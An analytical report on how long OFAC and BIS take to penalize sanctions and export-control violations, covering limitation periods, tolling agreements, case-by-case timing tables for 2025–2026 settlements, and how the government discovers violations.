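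Gracetown disclosed the payments on 11 January 2022, but OFAC or another federal agency already knew about them, so Gracetown got no credit for voluntary self-disclosure. The government therefore learned of the first payment at most 3.7 years after it was made. OFAC issued a pre-penalty notice on 8 October 2024, according to its *Penalty Notice* (2025). It imposed the fine 14 months later, 7.6 years after the first violation and 5.6 years after the last.

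OFAC could charge the last payment even under the old five-year rule, because the notice came seven months before the May 2025 deadline. Most of the earlier payments would have been too old to charge under that rule alone. OFAC's release gives only the first and last payment dates, so the counts in this table assume even spacing.

| Payments received | Approximate number | Five-year deadline | What kept them chargeable on 8 October 2024 |
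|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2018 to 24 April 2019 | 12 | April 2023 to April 2024 | The tolling agreement |
| 25 April to 7 October 2019 | 5 | April to October 2024 | The ten-year limit, even without tolling |
| 8 October 2019 to 7 May 2020 | 7 | October 2024 to May 2025 | The notice arrived within five years |

Without the new ten-year rule or a tolling agreement, OFAC would have been too late to charge about 17 of the 24 payments. The ten-year rule alone would have let it charge about five of those. The other dozen or so were too old for that rule to cover, so OFAC could charge them only because Gracetown had signed a tolling agreement.

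OFAC's release does not give the date or length of the agreement. Under the five-year limit, the agreement had to pause the clock for about 17.5 months to keep the first payment chargeable until the notice. A pause of just over 12 months might have been enough, because the payment would then still have been chargeable when the ten-year law took effect on 24 April 2024. But OFAC's guidance does not settle whether the ten-year limit covers a violation from before 24 April 2019 that was still chargeable only because of a tolling agreement.

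Refusing to sign the tolling agreement could have left Gracetown with a larger fine. OFAC knew of the payments by January 2022, 15 months before the limitation period for the first one would have ended, so it could have issued its notice in early 2023, charged all 24 payments and given a smaller discount. The maximum penalty was $368,136 per payment, or $8,835,264 for all 24. The final fine was 80% of that sum plus a separate $71,094 for failing to report blocked property, about $7.1 million in total. OFAC gave no further reduction for Gracetown's clean record, so the discount of about $1.8 million apparently rewarded the tolling agreement and the information that Gracetown supplied. Refusing would have saved Gracetown money if OFAC had let the limitation period for the first dozen payments run out, because the maximum for the rest would have been about $4.4 million.

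The reporting charge raises a different timing problem. Gracetown had ten business days in April 2018 to report the blocked property but took more than 45 months. If the violation was complete when the deadline passed, the five-year limitation period ended in April 2023. If the violation continued until Gracetown reported, the period didn't start until January 2022. In *Toussie v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court took the first view of a similar offence, holding that a man who never registered for the military draft committed his crime once, when the time for registering ran out. Because of the tolling agreement, OFAC may not have had to argue this point.

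Gracetown sued on 12 January 2026, according to Law360's docket entry *Gracetown, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Gracetown, Inc. Challenges OFAC’s $7.1 Million Penalty in Court* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in New York to cancel the penalty, partly on constitutional grounds. If a court also cancelled the pre-penalty notice, OFAC would have until at least April 2029 to issue a new one for the last dozen payments. Whether it could issue one for the first dozen would probably depend on how much time the tolling agreement had left.

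## Time from violation to penalty in OFAC cases

Gracetown's fine came 7.6 years after its first violation and 5.6 years after its last. The first gap is normal for OFAC, but the second is longer than in most cases. In 16 cases that OFAC announced between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, the median time to penalty was 7.2 years from the first violation and 3.7 years from the last.

### Choosing and dating the cases

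OFAC took 14 enforcement actions in 2025, according to *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* by the law firm Sidley. Eleven were settlements, and in the other three OFAC imposed a penalty without the other side's agreement. It announced at least eight more settlements in 2026, the latest on 13 October. None of these cases ended in a finding of violation.

The table below includes all eight 2026 cases and eight of the 14 from 2025. The other six, which lack confirmed violation dates, are the settlements with Haas Automation, Family International Realty, Key Holdings, Harman International, IPI Partners and Exodus Movement.

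Published accounts often give only the month or year of a violation. A date with only a month counts as the 15th, and one with only a year counts as 1 July. The accounts give only years for the GVA Capital, Unicat and IMG Academy violations, so each of these dates could be wrong by up to six months. Moving them all to the start or end of the year changes the two medians by at most about three months.

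The lags are measured from dealings with sanctioned people or places. They leave out failures to file a report or answer a subpoena, because a company can commit those long after its forbidden business has ended. For example, Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a small California freight forwarder, arranged the import of a $5,950 packing machine from a sanctioned Chinese supplier. OFAC dates the dealings from September 2023 to February 2024. Pegasus did not fully answer a subpoena until 8 August 2024, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). Counting the subpoena violations would cut the time from its last violation to the penalty from 2.6 years to 2.2.

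Accounts of the IMG Academy case give different dates for the school's dealings. National Law Review's *Narco Traffickers in the Classroom* (2026) gives 2018 to 2022, as did Hughes Hubbard, while ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) gives 2019 to 2025. OFAC's release (2026) described dealings over "five consecutive years", which fits 2018 to 2022. If the 2019 to 2025 dates were used instead, the medians for all 16 cases would be 7.0 and 3.6 years.

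The last column of the table shows whether OFAC gave credit for voluntary self-disclosure. For two cases, we inferred this from the penalty. In what OFAC calls an egregious case, usually one involving wilful or reckless conduct, the starting penalty is the legal maximum, or half of it if the company reported itself. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the maximum for Unicat, a Texas supplier of industrial catalysts, was $8.04 million and the starting penalty was half that, $4.02 million, so Unicat must have received the credit. GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture-capital firm, paid the maximum, so it almost certainly did not receive the credit.

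Most of the dates come from OFAC's announcements. The dates for GVA Capital come from Torres Trade Law's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight*, and those for Unicat come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The dates for the case of a lawyer who managed a Russian oligarch's family trust come from ABA Banking Journal (2025). The start date of the violations at ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange, comes from ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025).

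| Case | Announced | First violation | Last violation | First-violation lag (years) | Last-violation lag (years) | Self-disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVA Capital | June 2025 | 2018 | 2021 | 7.0 | 4.0 | No |
| Unicat | June 2025 | 2016 | 2021 | 9.0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Interactive Brokers | 15 July 2025 | July 2016 | January 2024 | 9.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Fracht FWO | 3 September 2025 | May 2022 | May 2022 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Unconfirmed |
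| ShapeShift | 22 September 2025 | December 2016 | October 2018 | 8.8 | 6.9 | Unconfirmed |
| Individual who sold a sanctioned person's house | 24 November 2025 | April 2023 | March 2024 | 2.6 | 1.7 | No |
| Gracetown | 4 December 2025 | 24 April 2018 | 7 May 2020 | 7.6 | 5.6 | No |
| Trust fiduciary | 9 December 2025 | April 2018 | June 2022 | 7.7 | 3.5 | No |
| IMG Academy | 12 February 2026 | 2018 | 2022 | 7.6 | 3.6 | No |
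| Syria real-estate officer | 25 February 2026 | January 2018 | December 2021 | 8.1 | 4.2 | No |
| TradeStation | 17 March 2026 | June 2021 | June 2022 | 4.8 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Adani Enterprises | 18 May 2026 | November 2023 | June 2025 | 2.5 | 0.9 | No |
| Rice Lake | 12 August 2026 | July 2019 | November 2021 | 7.1 | 4.7 | Yes |
| Individual who advised an Iranian software company | 10 September 2026 | June 2019 | July 2021 | 7.2 | 5.2 | No |
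| Pegasus | 9 October 2026 | 12 September 2023 | February 2024 | 3.1 | 2.6 | No |
| Bank of America | 13 October 2026 | 18 September 2021 | 24 April 2025 | 5.1 | 1.5 | For 62 of 475 violations |

### The typical delay

| | First-violation lag | Last-violation lag |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.2 years | 3.7 years |
| Range | 2.5 to 9.0 years | 0.9 to 6.9 years |
| Above five years | 11 of 16 cases (69%) | 3 of 16 cases (19%) |
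| Possible median with the six missing cases | 4.9 to 7.6 years | 3.0 to 4.1 years |

The bottom row shows how much the six missing cases could change the medians. If all six had very short lags, the median first-violation lag for the 22 cases would fall to 4.9 years, and if all six had very long lags, it would rise to 7.6. The median last-violation lag would change much less, so it is fairly safe to say that OFAC typically imposed penalties in this period three to four years after the last violation.

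The first-violation median is less stable because the cases fall into two groups. Ten have lags between 7.0 and 9.0 years and six have lags of 5.1 years or less, with nothing in between. A few more cases in the shorter group would move the median across that gap. The median of 7.2 years is also a poor estimate for any case in the shorter group.

The violations went on for a median of 2.2 years, ranging from one month at Fracht FWO, a Texas freight forwarder that chartered a sanctioned Venezuelan airline's plane, to seven and a half years at Interactive Brokers. In 11 of the 16 cases, a record of the first violation would have been more than five years old by the time OFAC announced the case, though investigators would usually have asked for it before the announcement.

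Part of the delay in the 2025 cases may come from the change of administration rather than the investigations. OFAC announced two actions before President Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025 and then none until mid-June. Sidley attributes the gap to the new administration working out its priorities. A case ready in February could have waited four months for that reason alone, though that is short compared with the median delay of several years.

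### Adani and other quick cases

Adani Enterprises, a large Indian company, settled for $275 million eleven months after its last violation. Between November 2023 and June 2025, it bought cargoes of Iranian liquefied petroleum gas from a Dubai trader who claimed that the gas came from Oman and Iraq. Adani paid for 32 of the cargoes in dollars. The payments passed through US banks, so OFAC could treat each one as a violation of US sanctions.

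OFAC (2026) described several warnings that Adani failed to follow up. The papers for the first cargo named the Omani port of Sohar, which had no facilities for exporting fully refrigerated gas. The price was well below the market rate, and in February 2024 the trader's bank held up a payment over doubts about where the gas came from. Adani's staff checked names against the sanctions list and accepted the shipping papers, some of which appear to have been fake.

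After public reports in June 2025 that Adani was importing Iranian gas, the company immediately suspended all its imports of the gas, hired American lawyers to investigate and volunteered their findings to OFAC. The disclosure came too late to earn self-disclosure credit, but OFAC settled for about $109 million less than the maximum penalty, partly because Adani cooperated.

The exposure ended Adani's conduct, so nearly all the time between its last violation and its penalty was spent processing the case. The same is true of the American who managed Syrian property companies and stopped only after receiving a subpoena, but that case took another 4.2 years. The time limit can't explain why Adani's case was faster, because OFAC had until November 2033 to start a case over Adani's first payment. A more likely reason is that Adani paid for a fast and thorough investigation of itself, which most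 individuals could not afford.

The case against SkyGeek Logistics, a New York seller of aviation products, was also quick, settling within a year of the violations. OFAC announced it on 31 December 2024, a day before the period covered by the table. SkyGeek paid $22,172 over shipments and attempted refunds to companies in the United Arab Emirates that OFAC had recently sanctioned. The company had reported itself, and OFAC had only a handful of transactions to examine.

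OFAC can also impose a penalty quickly without the violator's cooperation. In November 2025 it fined an individual $4,677,552 for mortgaging, renovating and selling a house that belonged to a sanctioned person. OFAC found that the individual had acted wilfully and had not disclosed the violations, yet it imposed the penalty just 20 months after the last violation. House sales in the United States leave deeds and mortgage papers, which probably helped.

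Finding a violation early doesn't guarantee a quick settlement either. Seven weeks after the first violation by Pegasus, a freight forwarder, US customs officers detained the machine it had helped import. The settlement took almost three more years, including the six months Pegasus spent correcting its answer to the subpoena.

### Interactive Brokers and other slow cases

Interactive Brokers, an online brokerage, agreed in July 2025 to pay about $11.8 million for 12,367 violations. The earliest dated from July 2016, nine years before the settlement, and the latest from January 2024, 18 months before it. The broker had served customers in several sanctioned places, including Iran, Cuba and Syria, and had also handled trades that other sanctions programmes prohibited.

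The nine years therefore partly reflect how OFAC groups violations into cases. It could have brought a separate case for each weakness in the broker's controls, and some of those cases would have had much shorter first-violation lags. A single settlement saves work for both sides, but the first-violation lag for the whole case is then measured from the oldest transaction and the last-violation lag from the newest.

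Bank of America's first-violation lag depends on which violations are counted. The bank paid $11,662,930 for 475 violations that came from four separate problems, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026). The largest problem was that its software routed international payments using a list that included sanctioned banks. The bank sent 403 payments to or through them between February 2022 and March 2025. A separate flaw in its customer checks let sanctioned people use their accounts from September 2021. The lag would be 4.7 years if measured from the routing payments alone, but the customer accounts raise it to 5.1 years, above the five-year line.

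The bank also slowed the investigation by giving OFAC incomplete answers, sometimes over long periods, and received no discount for cooperation. The timing may also have depended on other agencies, since the U.S. Treasury announced the OFAC settlement as part of a package of more than $1.21 billion in penalties against the bank.

Unicat also had a first-violation lag of nine years. Between 2016 and 2021, its former chief executive and other staff sold to customers in Iran and to a sanctioned Venezuelan buyer, and tried to hide some of the business. Senior managers who take part in a violation are unlikely to report it, which may be why the sales went on for about five years. OFAC settled the case about four years after the sales ended.

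ShapeShift had the longest gap between last violation and settlement in the table, at 6.9 years. The exchange's violations ended in October 2018, and it was defunct by the time it settled for $750,000 in September 2025. The size of the case doesn't explain the wait, since OFAC settled with Adani for more than 300 times as much in under a year.

A much smaller case also took years, settling 4.7 years after the last export. Rice Lake Weighing Systems, a Wisconsin scale manufacturer, bought the Italian company Dini Argeo in November 2016, according to Willkie's *Wisconsin-based company settles Iran-related apparent violations* (2026). Between July 2019 and November 2021, Dini sold weighing equipment to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates, knowing the equipment would go on to a customer in Iran. Rice Lake disclosed eight violations to OFAC and paid $60,764.

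Rice Lake and SkyGeek were both small companies that reported themselves and paid small penalties, but the time from last violation to penalty was several times as long for Rice Lake. One possible reason is that Rice Lake's violations took place at a foreign subsidiary and the exports passed through a distributor in a third country, which would have given investigators more documents to collect. Rice Lake may also have found the exports late, and self-disclosure can speed up a case only after the company has discovered the violations and reported them.

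In the table, self-disclosure made little difference to the delay. The median time from last violation to penalty was 3.9 years for the four companies that received credit for self-disclosure, and 3.6 years for the ten that received none or, like Bank of America, received it for only a few violations. Four cases are too few to show that disclosure has no effect. OFAC took 3.8 years to settle with TradeStation, another broker that disclosed its own violations, over 481 violations from a single year.

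### Signs of the ten-year limit

Eight of the 16 cases include violations from before 24 April 2019, which the ten-year limit does not cover. They are GVA Capital, Unicat, Interactive Brokers, ShapeShift, Gracetown, the trust fiduciary, IMG Academy and the Syria real-estate officer. All of ShapeShift's violations were that old. OFAC must have reached these early violations through tolling agreements, earlier notices or waivers. These older ways of gaining time therefore explain the long lags from first violation to penalty in this period at least as much as the new ten-year limit does.

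The effect of the new limit is clearest in the case of a US resident who advised one of Iran's leading software companies. OFAC sent its first subpoena in January 2025, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026). The violations had begun in June 2019, so under the old five-year limit some of them would already have been too old to penalize. By the settlement in September 2026, even the last violation, from July 2021, was more than five years old.

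The longer limit may have helped in Rice Lake's case too. When the case settled in August 2026, any exports before August 2021 were more than five years old, and under the old limit OFAC would have had three months left to act on the last export.

There is no sign so far that the longer limit has made OFAC slower. The median lag from last violation to penalty was 3.7 years for both the 2025 and 2026 cases. But the table has only eight cases for each year, and OFAC probably began many of the investigations before the law changed.

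A better test would compare these cases with those of 2023, the last full year under the old limit. Sidley counted 17 OFAC actions that year, but no median is available for them. Very long delays were possible before the extension, however. In December 2023, Nasdaq settled over services that its former Armenian subsidiary had provided to an Iranian-owned bank until 2014. That lag of about nine years from the last violation is longer than any in the table.

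The 12 actions of 2024 fall on both sides of the change and include a similar mix of delays. In December, OFAC settled with Aiotec, a German company that had conspired between 2015 and 2019 to send a plastics plant from Australia to Iran (OFAC, 2024). The settlement came about 9.4 years after the conduct began and 5.4 years after it ended. Two weeks earlier, OFAC had fined an American who bought and ran a hotel in Iran between 2019 and 2022 (OFAC, 2024). That fine came about 5.4 years after the conduct began and 2.4 years after it ended.

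## Time from violation to penalty in export-control cases

BIS takes about as long as OFAC to announce a penalty after a company's last violation. In nine BIS settlements between July 2025 and August 2026, the median was 3.6 years, against 3.7 in OFAC's cases. The median time from the first violation was 5.3 years for BIS and 7.2 for OFAC, but that gap is weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks.

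### Choosing and dating the cases

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists the agency's administrative cases from October 2024 to September 2025. Six are export-control settlements from 2025, with Haas Automation, Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, Cadence Design Systems, Andritz, LuminUltra and Hallewell Ventures. The penalties listed for the full year add up to $108,070,105, the total BIS reports, so the list probably includes every settlement with a fine. At least eight more settlements followed in 2026, with Exyte, Applied Materials, Vizocom, Teledyne FLIR, Solventum, Coastal PVA, Bosch and Plexon.

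Penalty totals for the last three months of 2025 are less certain. BIS gives $108 million as its total for both the fiscal year and the calendar year, but the six known settlements come to about $104 million. Either BIS imposed some $4 million in other penalties in those three months, or it used the fiscal-year figure twice.

The table covers nine of these 14 settlements. The other five (Haas, Alpha and Omega, Andritz, LuminUltra and Solventum) lack confirmed violation dates. Unicat, which appears among the OFAC cases, is excluded here because BIS's order against it dates from 20 December 2024.

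The date rules are the same as for OFAC. Each lag ends on the date of BIS's order or, for Vizocom, Bosch and Plexon, the date of the announcement. Most violation dates come from BIS's papers. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) gives the dates for Exyte, and MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026) gives those for Plexon, which sold neural recording systems to a party on the Entity List. BIS seldom says outright that a company failed to report itself, so "none mentioned" in the last column means only that the published papers contain no mention of a disclosure.

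| Case | Order or announcement | First violation | Last violation | First-violation lag (years) | Last-violation lag (years) | Self-disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 28 July 2025 | 30 September 2015 | 16 December 2021 | 9.8 | 3.6 | None mentioned |
| Hallewell Ventures | 30 September 2025 | 12 March 2022 | 12 March 2022 | 3.6 | 3.6 | None mentioned |
| Exyte | 7 January 2026 | 8 March 2021 | 24 March 2022 | 4.8 | 3.8 | Yes |
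| Applied Materials | 11 February 2026 | 8 November 2020 | 18 July 2022 | 5.3 | 3.6 | None mentioned |
| Vizocom | 25 February 2026 | 22 May 2019 | 22 May 2019 | 6.8 | 6.8 | None mentioned |
| Teledyne FLIR | 26 February 2026 | 23 March 2017 | 12 December 2024 | 8.9 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Coastal PVA | 13 April 2026 | May 2021 | May 2024 | 4.9 | 1.9 | No |
| Bosch | 17 June 2026 | 16 September 2020 | 26 September 2024 | 5.8 | 1.7 | Yes |
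| Plexon | 17 August 2026 | 10 February 2022 | 30 August 2023 | 4.5 | 3.0 | Unconfirmed |

The next table sets the results beside OFAC's.

| | First-violation lag, BIS | First-violation lag, OFAC | Last-violation lag, BIS | Last-violation lag, OFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.3 years | 7.2 years | 3.6 years | 3.7 years |
| Range | 3.6 to 9.8 years | 2.5 to 9.0 years | 1.2 to 6.8 years | 0.9 to 6.9 years |
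| Above five years | 5 of 9 (56%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 1 of 9 (11%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Possible median with the known missing cases | 4.7 to 7.8 years | 4.9 to 7.6 years | 1.8 to 3.7 years | 3.0 to 4.1 years |

Because there are only nine cases, the five missing ones could change either BIS median substantially. If all five had very short lags, the median last-violation lag would fall by half.

### Cadence

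Cadence, a US company, sells software and hardware for designing chips and testing the designs. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List for using US parts in supercomputers believed to support nuclear-weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which was NUDT under another name. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* counts 56 exports to CSCC between 30 September 2015 and 1 September 2020, worth $45.3 million.

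Staff in China had plenty of signs of who the customer was. The street address in Cadence's database did not exist, but it closely matched one on the NUDT campus. In May 2015 an employee emailed colleagues warning them to be careful what they called the customer. Technicians installed the hardware on the campus, and one of them called the site military. Executives elsewhere had hints too. In 2016 a vice president wrote that CSCC made the chips for a Chinese supercomputer that had recently been the world's fastest.

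Cadence's lawyers in the United States noticed the link in September 2020, when a change in the export rules led them to check customers more closely. They blocked the account. Cadence then moved CSCC's software and chip designs to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with CSCC, and tried to move the hardware too. BIS added two charges for this conduct. Three more charges cover software downloads by Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron, which could still access Cadence's servers after BIS had listed them.

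The company's US lawyers therefore learned of the first violation about five years after it happened, though some of its sales staff knew almost immediately. The settlement came nearly five years after the lawyers found out. The last-violation lag of 3.6 years is counted from the downloads, a separate and much less serious problem. Without them, the lag would be 4.5 years, counted from the end of the transfer to Phytium around 1 February 2021.

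By the time of the order, most of the case was too old for the ordinary five-year limitation period. All 34 charges for sales of hardware, software and chip designs concern exports before July 2020. Those exports were worth $35.4 million, or 78% of the value of the exports to CSCC. The limitation period for the first export ended on 30 September 2020, the same month the lawyers found the problem.

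BIS settled with Cadence on a proposed charging letter, which does not stop the limitation period from running. BIS could still include the older charges because Cadence waived the limitation defence in the settlement, as Applied Materials did. A tolling agreement probably does not explain the earliest charge, because Cadence would have had to sign it by the end of September 2020. But a company can waive the defence even after the period has expired.

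The ten-year limit for sanctions did not help BIS either, because the charges under IEEPA were already more than five years old when Congress passed that limit.

Prosecutors could reach old conduct more easily because they charged a single conspiracy. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), filed on the day of BIS's order, Cadence pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that the Department dates from February 2015 to April 2021. The time limit for bringing the charge ran from the conspiracy's last act, so prosecutors could include conduct more than ten years old and still have about nine months left to file. Cadence nevertheless agreed that the charge was not too old and waived the right to argue otherwise.

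Cadence probably waived its defence against BIS because of the conspiracy charge. Contesting the old civil charges would have gained it little while prosecutors could still punish the whole scheme. The forfeiture in the plea agreement alone equalled the full $45.3 million.

BIS again relied on old emails. One was a June 2014 request for training invitations for "seven guys" from CSCC. In response, Cadence's staff addressed seven letters to NUDT's computer school. The request came 15 months before the first violation and 11 years before the settlement.

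### Teledyne FLIR

Teledyne FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras, paid $1 million in February 2026 for 19 violations. The violations came from four unrelated problems, the oldest in 2017 and the newest in 2024.

The nine oldest charges concern cameras that FLIR's Swedish subsidiary built with American parts and sent to China. Such a camera falls under US export rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*, FLIR undervalued the parts, for example by leaving out the value of a lens it had shipped with a camera core. In an invented example, a $900 core makes up 22.5% of the value of a $4,000 camera, so the camera needs no American licence. Counting a $300 lens as well raises the share to 30%, so the camera does need a licence.

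FLIR noticed the error in 2018, while reviewing how it classified its cameras, and reported it to BIS. The tenth charge also dates from 2018. FLIR and a Chinese drone manufacturer agreed on a "market collaboration fee" for a new drone camera, partly to raise the camera's price until the American share of it fell below 25%. BIS treated this as evasion.

The last eight charges were resolved much faster. In June 2024 BIS began listing addresses that shell companies use, without company names, including a room in a Hong Kong office building. Teledyne, which had bought FLIR in 2021, promptly asked its software supplier whether the screening program would catch such addresses. The supplier replied that it was working on it. Teledyne FLIR still shipped cameras to the room eight times between 19 June and 12 December. An employee spotted the problem in February 2025, the company reported it soon afterwards,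 and BIS settled within about a year.

The same settlement came more than seven years after the 2018 disclosure. The table's last-violation lag of 1.2 years therefore applies only to the Hong Kong shipments. If BIS had settled the Swedish exports separately on the same day, their last-violation lag would have been 7.9 years.

All ten of the oldest charges were past the ordinary five-year limit by the end of 2023. Neither the order nor the charging letter explains why the limit did not bar them. The most likely explanation is a waiver in the settlement agreement, since the Cadence and Applied Materials cases and BIS's *Order Relating to Vizocom ICT* all show one in nearly the same words. FLIR may also have signed a tolling agreement after its disclosure, because BIS's rules allow the agency to require one from a company that wants more time to finish its report.

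Another FLIR case, which the company disclosed itself, also took years to reach a penalty. FLIR paid BIS $307,922 on 30 April 2021, two weeks before Teledyne bought the company (BIS 2021). It had told officials that a new heat sensor was designed specifically for smartphones while planning to sell it for military use. European Sanctions' *BIS announces $300k settlement with FLIR Systems* (2021) dates the false statements from November 2012 to December 2013, so the settlement came about 7.4 years after the last of them.

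The remaining charge in the 2026 case is the closest thing in these settlements to a missing usage record. In May 2020 BIS licensed FLIR to send one camera, worth $1,000, to its Shanghai office for demonstrations. The licence required the office to record the date of each demonstration, the customer, the general location and the camera's model or serial number, so that BIS could check how the office used it. The office kept no such records between May 2020 and July 2023. BIS could penalize the failure, but without the records it could not find out who had seen the camera.

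### Exyte, Coastal PVA and the single-violation cases

Exyte, a German engineering company, received its penalty 3.8 years after its last violation, even though it had disclosed the violations itself after an internal review. Its Chinese subsidiary arranged for local distributors to deliver 884 flowmeters, controllers and similar parts, worth $2.85 million, for a chip factory that SMIC's Beijing subsidiary was building. The parts never left China, but US rules also cover transfers within a country. The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers* reports that the staff knew who would use the parts but did not realize they needed a licence. Exyte paid $1.5 million, about a quarter of the maximum penalty.

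Coastal PVA, a small Californian company, sold SMIC soft brushes for cleaning silicon wafers. Bodden (2026), in *BIS Enforcement Action Against Coastal PVA Technology Signals Continued Scrutiny*, counts 18 violations over three years. The sales totaled only about $400,000. Coastal had no written export procedures, and according to Kharon, an executive told BIS after its inquiry that the company had not known the sales were illegal. KPMG (2026) notes that Coastal stopped the sales when BIS told it they were illegal. The government had therefore found the violations by about the time they ended, and most of the 1.9 years from then until the penalty was processing time. BIS set a penalty of $1.7 million but suspended all of it because Coastal had little ability to pay, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026).

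Vizocom, another Californian company, had the longest gap in the table between last violation and penalty, although BIS charged it with a single act. It had won a contract to supply the US Navy with 450 military antennas from a particular American manufacturer. On 22 May 2019 an employee sent the antenna's specifications to a factory in China, which made copies for $6 each that the Navy bought for about $367 each. A grand jury indicted two employees for fraud in April 2022, less than three years after the violation, but BIS did not announce its settlement until February 2026.

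The five-year limit on BIS's only charge had expired 21 months earlier. Unless Vizocom had already signed a tolling agreement, it could have used the expired limit to defeat the case. Instead, it waived that defence and agreed to pay $374,474, the maximum penalty for the charge, in instalments over five years.

Hallewell Ventures, which belongs to the Russian businessman Albert Avdolyan, paid the same amount for one flight. In March 2022 its private jet, which has American engines, flew from the Maldives to Moscow and stayed there for 25 days without a licence. BIS proved this from flight records, which show where an aircraft has been even if its owner doesn't cooperate. The records also show more than 70 later flights and maintenance events. BIS regards each later flight as a further violation but charged none of them. If it had charged the latest one it mentions, in November 2024, the last-violation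 lag would have been 0.9 years instead of 3.6.

### Why OFAC's cases look older

Pairing each of the 16 OFAC cases with each of the nine BIS cases gives 144 pairs. The OFAC case took longer from first violation to penalty in 78 pairs (54%), and longer from last violation to penalty in 85 (59%). If the two agencies were equally slow, both figures would be around 50%. The median times from first violation differ by almost two years, in large part because no OFAC case falls between 5.1 and 7.0 years.

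The limitation period explains little of the small difference between OFAC and BIS. If OFAC were using its ten-year limit to work more slowly, its lags from last violation to penalty should be clearly longer than BIS's, and they are not. BIS also penalized conduct more than five years old in five of its nine cases, despite its five-year limit. However, all nine companies settled. The limit matters more when a company refuses to waive it, and the table has no such cases.

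The age of the broken rule is a better explanation. No violation can be older than the rule, and companies tend to break a new restriction soon after it starts because they continue business that was previously legal. This is clear in the five BIS cases where the restriction's start date is known.

| Case | Restriction began | Time until the first violation | Longest possible first-violation lag (years) | Actual first-violation lag (years) |
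|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 18 February 2015 | 7 months | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Applied Materials | 25 September 2020 | 6 weeks | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Exyte | 18 December 2020 | 11 weeks | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Coastal PVA | 18 December 2020 | 5 months | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Hallewell Ventures | 24 February 2022 | 2 weeks | 3.6 | 3.6 |

In all five cases, the lag from first violation to penalty was within eight months of the longest possible, given when the restriction took effect. Three of the cases concern SMIC, which BIS restricted only in late 2020, so their lags could not have reached seven or eight years by early 2026. OFAC enforces much older restrictions, such as those on Iran and Cuba, which allow for longer lags. OFAC's case against Gracetown also had a lag close to the longest possible, because the company took its first forbidden payment 18 days after the government sanctioned its former owner.

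The BIS median of 5.3 years is a poor forecast for AI chips. In early December 2026, the longest possible lag from violation to penalty under the October 2022 chip rule was only about 4.2 years. That maximum will grow as the rule gets older.

BIS is short of investigators, but the effect on the delay is hard to measure. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that its investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. Torres (2026) reports in *Export Controls Are Entering a New Era* that the administration asked for 370 more enforcement posts and an enforcement budget of $301 million, up from $122 million.

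A staff shortage should lengthen processing time, and the seven-year wait after FLIR's first disclosure fits that. Yet BIS takes no longer than OFAC to impose a penalty after the last violation, and without comparable figures for OFAC's staff, we can't tell whether BIS would be faster without the shortage. The shortage may limit the number of cases BIS brings more than it slows them. In the year to September 2025, BIS sent 455 warning letters and reached 11 export-control settlements, according to its annual report.

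In the BIS cases, unlike the OFAC cases, self-disclosure is associated with a shorter wait. The median time from last violation to penalty was 1.7 years for the three companies that reported themselves and 3.6 years for the five with no known disclosure. However, Teledyne FLIR's figure does not reflect the longer wait for its older charges, and Exyte, which reported itself, waited longer than most of the companies with no known disclosure.

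## How violations are discovered, and how long discovery takes

The government often knows about a violation years before it announces a penalty. In 11 recent BIS and OFAC cases, the earliest known sign that officials were aware of a violation came a median of 2.9 years after the first violation. The penalty came a median of 3.5 years after that sign.

### When the government and the company found out

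The 11 come from 28 cases: the 16 OFAC and nine BIS cases timed above, OFAC's October 2026 settlement with the network-equipment maker Extreme Networks, and BIS's 2026 settlements with Solventum, a medical-products company, and Container Manufacturing, which supplies presses for making drinks-can lids. "The government" here includes customs officers and prosecutors, because they can also collect evidence or pass on a lead.

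| Case | Agency | First known sign that the government knew | Government's discovery lag (years) | Processing time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | OFAC | Customs detains a machine, about 31 October 2023 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Teledyne FLIR | BIS | The company's disclosure, 2018 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Adani Enterprises | OFAC | Public reports, June 2025 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Applied Materials | BIS | Subpoena, August 2022 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
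| Container Manufacturing | BIS | BIS contacts the company, about March 2025 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Vizocom | BIS | Indictment of two employees, April 2022 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Coastal PVA | BIS | BIS inquiry, about May 2024 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Gracetown | OFAC | The company's disclosure, 11 January 2022 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Syria real-estate officer | OFAC | Subpoena, about December 2021 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Extreme Networks | OFAC | The company's disclosure, October 2022 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
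| Individual who advised an Iranian software company | OFAC | Subpoena, January 2025 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Median | | | 2.9 | 3.5 |

Most of these discovery lags are upper limits, because officials may have learned of the violation before the date in the table. For example, prosecutors indicted the Vizocom employees in April 2022 but must have investigated them first. Where officials knew earlier, the true discovery lag is shorter and the processing time is longer.

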